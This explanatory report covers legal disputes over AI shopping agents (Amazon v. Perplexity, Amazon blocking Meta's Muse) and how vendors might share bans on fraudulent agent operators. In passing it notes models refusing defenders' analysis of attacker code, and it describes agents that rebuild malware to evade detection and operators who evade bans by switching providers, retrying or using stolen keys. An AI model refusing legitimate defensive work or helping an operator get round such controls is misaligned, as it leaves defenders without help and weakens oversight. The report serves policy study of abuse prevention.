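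Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems while the case continued. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that the judge thought Amazon would probably show that it had not authorised the access, even though the customers had. The judge also ordered Perplexity to destroy its copies of the Amazon data obtained through that access.

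The order never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, paused it on 17 March, the day it was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). Three of its judges unanimously cancelled the order on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026).

Their reasoning depended on how Comet works, which Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out in detail:

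1. The browser on the customer's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back an instruction, such as which button to press.
4. The assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which sends any new request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. Amazon argued that the access was still Perplexity's own because those servers direct the assistant's actions, but the judges disagreed. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without permission, and "whoever" means a person or a company. The judges considered the assistant a tool and concluded that the customer uses it to access Amazon. The California claim failed for the same reason.

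The judges also relied on the principle that courts should read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity's conduct were hacking, its customers might be criminally liable for helping. HaystackID, a company that handles electronic evidence, notes that the judges found Amazon's evidence of harm abstract, because its expert couldn't fully reproduce the claimed security risks.

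The result is sensible for a law against break-ins, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on where the software runs. If Perplexity ran the browser on its own servers, Amazon might receive exactly the same clicks but have a much stronger claim. The manufacturer's vendor could face this problem if its agent signed in to the marketplace from the vendor's machines.

### What the ruling left open

ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) stresses that the court ruled only on whether Amazon was likely to win under these two laws, based on the evidence available at that stage. The court did not decide whether Perplexity had permission or whether Amazon had suffered the $5,000 loss that the CFAA requires. It also left open whether a developer with more control over its agent might count as accessing a site, and whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as negligence or trespass.

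A footnote preserved Amazon's right to regulate access through its terms of service. Contract claims can be effective, as in an earlier case cited by Ropes & Gray, in which hiQ, a company that collected data from public LinkedIn profiles, sued LinkedIn. The Ninth Circuit rejected LinkedIn's argument under the CFAA, but hiQ was later found to have broken LinkedIn's user agreement. hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban.

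The ruling doesn't require Amazon to admit agents, either. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that unauthorised agents violate the conditions those customers had accepted. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them.

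The case against Perplexity also continues. Amazon asked for a rehearing by a larger group of judges, as Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (2026) reports. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted.

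At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). The judge has since dismissed part of the amended complaint but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 1 December). Perplexity could therefore still lose over some versions of its product.

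### Enforcing the rules against customers

Amazon's conditions of use most clearly bind its customers, because customers accepted them. If Amazon can't sue the company behind an agent for hacking, it could close the accounts of customers who use the agent, or even sue them. HaystackID quotes the technology writer Mike Masnick, who compares such lawsuits to those that record companies once brought against their own customers for sharing music. Amazon has an obvious commercial reason not to sue its customers, but a platform with less to lose might do so.

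A customer in such a dispute may also lack the evidence to defend themselves. Their instructions may be in their own account, but the record of what the agent did next is on Perplexity's servers. The customer can't stop Perplexity from deleting that record on its normal schedule, and getting it through a court could require a separate demand to the company. The manufacturer should therefore save its own copy of the agent's messages and orders as soon as the marketplace threatens a ban.

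Commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, Eric Goldman recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against the maker of software that brokers used to buy tickets. The software maker may have done more to help its customers than Perplexity does, for example by passing on their purchase requests. Goldman expects courts to look more closely at what agent makers do for their users, which could make outcomes inconsistent and cases expensive to defend.

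### When a platform should be able to exclude agents

Amazon compares agents to food-delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also says Comet's assistant gives customers worse service, for instance by not offering to add a product to an existing delivery. Amazon designed its store around pages that recommend products to each customer, so it also has a commercial interest in people seeing those pages.

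The customer also has a strong case, because the account and the money are theirs and they may find the assistant quicker or easier to use than the website. The appeals court wrote that the order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". EFF, a digital-rights group that supported Perplexity's position in court, agrees that the customer is operating the tool. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization, also urged the judges to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law.

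Goldman argues that websites need to be able to keep out attackers, but that they will also claim more control than they need. If every site could decide which tools its visitors may use, people might have to check each site's terms before visiting it.

The strength of a platform's case for banning agents depends on who is harmed by their mistakes. On Wikipedia, volunteers have to check an agent's edits, and readers may be misled by the errors they miss. Wikipedia therefore has a good case for excluding agents altogether. When an agent buys the wrong printer ink on Amazon, the customer bears most of the loss. Amazon can reasonably demand that agents identify themselves, protect passwords and obey rate limits, but it has a weaker case for refusing an agent that does all three.

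Platforms will find it hard to get agents identified if they use identification mainly to exclude them. Perplexity had little reason to label its assistant when Amazon had already said it would not admit the assistant. The marketplace could encourage labelling by letting labelled agents send 20 messages a day and suspending unlabelled ones. The manufacturer could then contact its most important suppliers without hiding that it uses an agent, though it would have to drop the other 280 messages.

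## Making a ban hold across several vendors

A marketplace can close an account, but the operator keeps the agent and can take it elsewhere. Suppose a fraudster's agent writes forged invoices and emails them to manufacturers, and the company whose model it uses notices and bans the fraudster. The fraudster still has the harness, the mailing list and the instructions, and can replace the model with one from another company.

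### The chance that one provider says yes

Suppose eight providers sell models good enough for this job, and each would refuse the agent 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all eight refuse is 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or 43%, so the chance that at least one serves the agent is 57%. For *n* providers that each refuse with probability *q*, the formula is:

Chance that at least one serves the agent = 1 − *q*<sup>*n*</sup>

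If each of the eight refused 99% of the time, the agent would have about an 8% chance of finding one that didn't. That chance rises with the number of providers. AI Central's *Escape Velocity* reports that OpenCode, an open-source programming agent, can send its requests to more than 75 providers, and that changing the model only requires a change of settings. With 75 providers that each refuse 99% of the time, the chance would be 53%. The real number of choices is probably smaller, because many providers resell the same models.

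The refusals won't be fully independent, because providers that look for the same warning signs will tend to refuse the same agents. This overlap lowers an agent's chance of getting service, which would fall to 10% if all eight providers always made the same decision. A shared ban is meant to produce this agreement.

Other departures from the simple model help the fraudster. If seven providers always refused and the eighth refused only 20% of the time, the average refusal rate would still be 90%, but the agent would get service 80% of the time. An operator can also open new accounts and try again. Three independent attempts at each of the eight providers would raise the chance of getting service from 57% to 92%.

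Some operators don't need an account of their own. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole AI access keys from the companies they broke into and used one of those keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Banning the criminals' own accounts would not have disabled that key.

### What a shared ban needs

For several vendors to keep the fraudster out, they would need six things:

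- **A common identifier.** If one provider knows the fraudster by an email address and another by a card number, they can't tell that they have the same customer. As with a ban on a single platform, the identifier should point to the operator and not just to the agent.
- **Evidence that others can check.** A second provider should be able to see the forged invoices, with signed records of the requests that produced them.
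- **A trigger.** The vendors have to agree beforehand on what justifies an entry, such as confirmed fraud.
- **A duty to act.** Otherwise each vendor can read the entry and keep the customer.
- **A time limit.** An entry without one can outlive the conduct, the company and the people who remember the evidence.
- **An appeal.** Somebody other than the vendor that made the entry has to be able to remove it.

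Web browsers, card networks, social networks and security teams have all tried to share bans or warnings, and no system has all six.

### Browsers and website certificates

A website's certificate is a signed statement from an issuer that a cryptographic key belongs to that site. Browsers accept certificates only from issuers they trust. To withdraw trust, an issuer can revoke a single certificate, or a browser maker can stop trusting the issuer.

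Revoking single certificates works badly. *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025), a study of what happens to certificates when a site changes its hosting company, calls revocation "rarely effective in practice" and explains that most browsers connect anyway if they can't reach the service that reports revocations. One certificate can also cover several sites, so cancelling it for one may disrupt the rest.

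*Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) followed about 675,000 certificates that remained valid after the domain names behind them had lapsed. Some 33,000 of these names had since gone to new owners, and an attacker might be able to use the old certificates to impersonate the new owners' sites. Even in this riskier group, eight out of nine certificates expired without being revoked.

A payment service that checks a shared ban list would face the same choice as a browser. When the list is unreachable, the service can either let payments through, including those from banned agents, or refuse them all and stop everybody's business. *Atlas* (2026), a design for connected devices from different manufacturers, avoids much of this problem. Each manufacturer regularly publishes a compressed list of its cancelled certificates, and other companies download a copy to check locally. The check works without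 a connection, but the copy may be out of date by as much as the interval between downloads.

Distrusting a whole issuer is far more effective. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) states that an issuer must provide value to Chrome's users that exceeds the risk of continuing to trust it. In May 2025 Google announced that two issuers, Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary, no longer met its expectations. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* explains that Chrome would by default reject certificates these two issued after 31 July 2025, and describes the announcement as the latest in a familiar series.

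This works because a site loses many of its visitors if Chrome users can't open it, so customers have a strong reason to leave an issuer that Chrome distrusts. Google also gave public notice and continued to trust older certificates, which the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* presents as a way to limit disruption.

The ban still has gaps. Companies can override Google's decision on their own machines. Dickson (2024) gave notice about another issuer, Entrust, in *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, and a reader immediately asked whether Gmail would also stop accepting Entrust's company-logo certificates. The decision about Chrome evidently didn't settle the matter for Gmail, even though Google runs both.

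### The card networks' list of terminated merchants

Mastercard keeps a list called MATCH of merchants that have lost the right to take card payments. Merchants get that right through a bank or similar company, which must check MATCH before accepting a new one. If it drops a merchant for a reason such as fraud, money laundering or too many disputed payments, it must add that merchant to the list within a few days. Each entry names the principal owners as well as the business, so an owner can't escape it just by founding another company. Entries stay on the list for five years.

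Mastercard's MATCH list comes closest to a working shared ban, because banks have to add merchants to it and check it. They may still accept a listed merchant, but few want the risk. The list's weaknesses are that Mastercard does not verify the entries and that a merchant normally has to persuade the bank that made the entry to remove it.

A listing can be harsh on a small business. A merchant can be listed if, in one month, its disputes exceed 1% of its Mastercard sales by number and total at least $5,000. A shop with 500 sales and six disputes of $900 each would meet both thresholds (1.2% and $5,400). If the bank then closed its account, the shop could find it very hard to take cards for five years. An AI version with the same rules would be effective against fraudsters, but it would sometimes also shut out an honest operator after one bad month.

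### Fingerprints of terrorist content

In December 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of fingerprints of terrorist images and videos. An industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, now runs it. When a member removes a video, it can add the fingerprint to the database, and other members can check their own users' uploads for matches. Unlike the hashes in a log's hash chain, these fingerprints are similar for similar files.

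After the attack on two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the killer's video in 24 hours. It blocked 1.2 million of them during upload, but the other 300,000 or so got onto the site before being removed. Because people had edited the video, companies shared fingerprints of more than 800 visibly different versions.

An agent would be even harder to recognise by fingerprint, since its operator can rewrite the instructions, replace the model and change the writing style. Fingerprints work best for things that stay the same, such as a stolen key or a known malicious file.

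Members of the forum don't have to remove content that matches an entry in the shared database. Each applies its own rules, which protects lawful uses such as news reports but lets content stay up on lenient sites. But an EU law that has applied since June 2022 lets national authorities order a platform to take down terrorist content within an hour. Outsiders can't inspect the database, so people affected by a wrong entry can't easily find it. Human-rights groups have also complained that automatic removals destroy evidence of war crimes.

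### Security threat sharing

Security teams have long shared information about attackers, such as the internet addresses and malicious files they use. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that do this. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists an exemption from antitrust liability among these protections. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) credits such sharing with helping contain Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that attacked American telecoms networks.

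A company's lawyers may reasonably hesitate to build a permanent ban list on the Act, because Congress has been renewing it for only months at a time. It lapsed from October to 12 November 2025, and again for a few days around the start of February 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the Act's current term ends on 11 December 2026. The House has passed an extension to 2035 as part of a defence bill. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that the Senate committee chairman, Rand Paul, insists that any long renewal include a provision on free speech.

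The same uncertainty affects Gold Eagle, a government clearinghouse. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) describes it as a joint project of the Treasury, Homeland Security and the Pentagon. Industry groups quoted in *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (Federal News Network, 2026) say it depends on the Act's protections. Gold Eagle helps AI companies, banks and utilities find and fix software flaws, which is a different job from keeping out a banned operator.

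Threat sharing is fast and flexible, but a company that receives a warning may ignore it. The table compares the four precedents, leaving out the revocation of single certificates.

| | Browsers' distrust of issuers | Card networks' list | Terrorist-content fingerprints | Threat sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | The issuer's own certificate | Business and owners | Fingerprint of a file | Addresses, domain names, files |
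| Evidence | Largely public | A reason code that Mastercard doesn't verify | Closed to outsiders | Depends on the sender |
| Trigger | The browser maker's judgement | A bank drops a merchant for a listed reason | A member finds prohibited content | The sender's choice |
| Duty to act | None between browser makers | Banks must check, but may accept | None from the database | None |
| Time limit | Until the browser maker restores trust | Five years | No public one | None in the Act |
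| Appeal | To the browser maker | To the bank that made the entry | To each platform | None |

The two strongest systems both control access to something hard to replace. A website can't easily do without Chrome's users, nor a shop without Mastercard. But an agent that loses access to one model can usually find another.

### The Salesloft Drift tokens

In August 2025, thieves stole access tokens belonging to Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent, which talks to potential customers on clients' websites. Clients had connected Drift to their customer records at Salesforce. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* quotes a Google analyst who knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

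*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app store. The thefts through Salesforce then stopped.

Kolhe (2026), in *When Your Agent Crosses Multiple Independent Systems, Who Vouches for It?*, blames the scale of the breach on the lack of a shared signal. Each of the 700 organisations trusted Drift's tokens separately, and Cloudflare, one of the victims, heard about the breach only on 23 August. Kolhe, who works for Okta, which sells identity software, recommends that providers notify one another instantly when credentials are revoked.

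This diagnosis is only partly right for the Salesforce records. Two companies cut off hundreds of customers' connections on one day, without waiting for the customers to act. Most of the damage occurred in the twelve days before anyone revoked the tokens, and instant notices would not have shortened that delay because nobody had yet ordered a revocation.

Kolhe's argument is much stronger for services outside Salesforce. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues reported that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a few Google accounts. Google had to revoke those tokens separately. The thieves had also searched the stolen records for passwords and keys to other services, and Kolhe counts 104 such keys in Cloudflare's data alone. Each key had its own issuer. A shared signal could have started this second round of cancellations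 several days earlier.

### The keys held by OpenCode

A similar breach in October 2026 shows how differently vendors can react to the same event. OpenCode's paid service, Console, stores customers' keys for other companies' models. An intruder got into an old system that OpenCode was about to shut down and reached the keys of 1.4% of Console's users. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* reports that the breach happened the night before 17 October, the day OpenCode told the affected users and the three providers.

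Some customers had already learned of it from their bills. One reported charges of $281 at OpenAI and $168 at Anthropic, and another estimated a loss of $1,700. According to Infobae's *Hackers vulneraron OpenCode* (2026), Anthropic revoked the keys it considered compromised, OpenAI helped customers regain access and refunded their credits, and Google suspended projects that showed signs of misuse. Customers with keys at all three companies therefore had to deal with three different responses.

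Deleting the key from Console did not protect a customer either. Clubic's *OpenCode piraté, des clés API exposées* warns that this doesn't cancel the key at the provider, so the thief can keep spending. An article sponsored by an identity-security vendor, and summarised by Lebanon24, argued that only the issuer can cancel such a key, at the request of an owner who may not know that it leaked. But the issuer doesn't always need a request. Anthropic cancelled keys on its own initiative, which it could do because somebody had told it about the breach.

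Often nobody tells the issuer that a key has been exposed. Consumer Reports' *KeyDrop Scans The Web for Publicly Exposed API Keys* describes a project that searches the public web for exposed keys and reports each one to the company that issued it. There are tens of thousands of these keys, and many never expire. The project also found that more companies could make reporting easier. A common reporting address and format would be an easy first step towards a shared ban. Few people would object, since honest owners want stolen keys cancelled.

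### What model providers tell one another

Model providers already exchange some information about attackers. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names six participants: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They can share three kinds of information:

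- weaknesses in models and their safeguards
- threats, including potential attackers and their methods
- dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

Recipients may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving threat detection and profiling attackers. The document mentions no duty to ban a customer whom another member has banned. If Anthropic warned OpenAI about the fraudster, OpenAI could presumably look for that person among its own customers and decide for itself whether to ban them.

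Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* confirms that members have shared all three kinds, and that the forum plans a trial with AI companies outside it. Neither document gives the number of warnings shared or of bans that followed. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* describes one use of such sharing, in which the three companies exchange information about customers who break their rules by using a model's answers to train a rival model. The companies have a commercial interest in stopping this, but may be less eager to share news about a fraudster who costs them nothing.

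Public reports on banned accounts don't enable other vendors to apply the same bans. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a ban as a way to cut off access to Claude, and Anthropic can't cut off access to anything else. The company says it shares what it learns with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", and it has published an analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026. The analysis may help another provider recognise a method, but it doesn't identify the customers.

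Even well-known attackers go by different names. Anthropic uses the internal label GTG-20006 for a Russian espionage group that it considers consistent with the one others call Midnight Blizzard. Analysts can match a few famous groups by hand, but they could hardly do so for thousands of small-time fraudsters.

The benefit of closer cooperation depends heavily on who takes part. Suppose six of the eight providers decided together and refused the agent 99% of the time, while the other two each refused it 90% of the time. The agent's chance of being served would fall from 57% to about 20% (1 − 0.99 × 0.9<sup>2</sup>), and almost all of that would come from the two outsiders.

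Customers have made the same complaint to NIST. Participants at its workshop on AI incidents asked for common reporting formats and coordinated ways to share information, ExecutiveGov reports. NIST plans to study what AI incidents require, but MeriTalk notes that the plan has no deadlines.

### Agents that run on the operator's own machine

The fraudster can avoid all eight providers by downloading a model and running it on their own computer. Most Chinese AI companies release models that anyone can run, and OpenCode works with models on the user's computer. No provider can then cut off service, and downloaded copies still work if the developer withdraws the model.

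Other companies can still make the agent less useful:

| Who can act | What they can do | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Shut down a rented machine | The operator owns the machine |
| Bank or payment service | Freeze the account that receives the money | The agent isn't after money, or the money has moved on |
| Email and network companies | Block its messages and addresses | The operator gets new ones |
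| Platform | Close the agent's account | The same conduct is possible on another platform |

The fraudster needs only one model provider, since providers are substitutes for one another, but may also need a host, an email service and a bank, because each does a different job. If there were eight of each, and each refused 90% of the time, the fraudster would have a 57% chance of finding at least one host that accepts, and the same chance for email and for a bank. The chance of finding all three would be 0.57<sup>3</sup>, or about 18%. A fraudster who used a machine at home instead of a host would need only email and a bank, and the chance would rise to 32%.

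A ban doesn't have to be perfect to deter an operator who wants a profit. Strict limits on new accounts can make spam cost more than it earns, even though nobody can change or shut down the model. But an operator who wants to spy on or harass people may accept the loss.

All this assumes that a person pays the bills and replaces what gets blocked. There is only indirect evidence on how much of that work an agent can do itself. In the Russian operation that Anthropic describes, agents registered web addresses, set up servers and rebuilt malicious software whenever security products detected it. People still chose the targets and adjusted the instructions. The iLands agents could pay for their own computing but depended on one company for email.

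Agents have therefore done several of the tasks needed to keep themselves running, but under human direction or on a company's platform. The Russian agents also used Claude, so Anthropic could ban their accounts. An agent that did the same work with a downloaded model would have no such account to ban. Before closing an account, a bank or host should look for links to other accounts, because software may open a replacement within minutes.

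### Competition law

If competitors agree not to serve a customer, a court may treat the agreement as an illegal boycott. But in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the US Supreme Court declined to treat a buying cooperative's expulsion of a member as automatically illegal. The Court would have been stricter with a group that controlled something its competitors needed, which could include access to the best AI models.

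The 2015 Act protects the exchange of threat information, but it expressly does not permit boycotts or the exchange of customer lists. Providers can therefore warn one another about an attack more safely than they can promise to refuse the attacker. This probably helps explain why the forum's agreement has no duty to act.

Regulators and courts have good reason to be suspicious of shared ban lists, because some of the customers that model providers most want to exclude are companies building cheaper rivals. A list meant for fraudsters could gradually become a list of competitors, especially if the providers kept the evidence secret. A legislature could reduce the risk by requiring all providers to refuse customers for a few serious offences and letting each provider decide about everything else.

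### Borders

A duty under one country's law doesn't bind a provider in another, and fraudsters will look for the provider with the weakest rules. Even a single company finds it hard to keep its service out of a country. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in Russia, but in October 2026 it banned a group of accounts that originated there, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI also passed information about the group to the authorities.

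Strong lists can cause the opposite problem by giving one vendor too much power. Google's decision about Netlock limited what the Hungarian company could sell to websites in its own country, although no Hungarian court had ruled on it. In Europe, a list that names individuals must also comply with data-protection law, which gives people the right to see and correct what a company holds about them.

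### Mistaken entries

A customer wrongly banned by one provider can switch to another, so the harm is limited, but not if the providers share their bans. Suppose the providers have 100,000 customers in common, 100 of them fraudsters, and each provider detects 90% of the fraudsters but wrongly bans 0.1% of the honest customers. A shared list based on one provider's bans would contain 90 fraudsters and about 100 honest customers.

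If two providers had to reach the same conclusion independently before a customer was listed, the list would contain 81 fraudsters and almost certainly no honest customers. But providers tend to make similar mistakes, as AI reviewers do. With a correlation of 0.4 between their decisions, the list would contain about 85 fraudsters and 40 honest customers. That is fewer than the 100 honest customers listed when one provider's decision is enough, but still too many for a ban that can't be lifted.

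A second provider's decision to ban a customer also has to rest on its own evidence. If it bans the customer only because the first provider did, a third will see two confirmations where there is only one. Each entry should therefore record what each provider observed itself.

Stolen keys make wrongful bans more likely. After the OpenCode breach, the suspicious requests came from honest customers' accounts. If the providers had shared a list of the account holders, those customers could have lost access to every provider that used it. A shared list should record stolen keys separately from dishonest customers.

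OpenCode also faced a uniform refusal while investigating the break-in. The AI models it used refused to analyse the attacker's code because it set off their safety filters. The team could continue only after OpenAI admitted it to a programme for verified defenders. Hugging Face had the same problem in July.

### Who keeps the list

Whoever controls a shared list can put people out of business and so needs supervision. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies plan a body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. FINRA can expel a broker from the industry, but the broker can appeal to a federal regulator and then to the courts. If the AI companies copied the power to expel without the outside appeal, they would have more power to exclude people than the card networks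 have, and the people they excluded would be no better protected.

A ban list is easiest to justify where the harm is serious, the identifier is reliable and a mistake is cheap to correct. That suggests different rules for different cases:

| Case | What vendors share | What they do | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leaked key | A fingerprint of the key | The issuer cancels it at once | The owner creates a new key |
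| Confirmed serious fraud | The operator's verified identity and the evidence | Each vendor reviews the evidence, and refuses service unless it can give a reason not to | After a year, or earlier if an outside panel upholds an appeal |
| Bulk messages on one marketplace | Nothing | Only the marketplace acts | Under the marketplace's own rules |

Vendors could start sharing leaked keys now, without a new law. The second row probably requires legislation, because competitors would have to refuse the same customer. The manufacturer's 300 identical messages fall under the third row, so its agent could lose its place on the marketplace but still pay invoices everywhere else.
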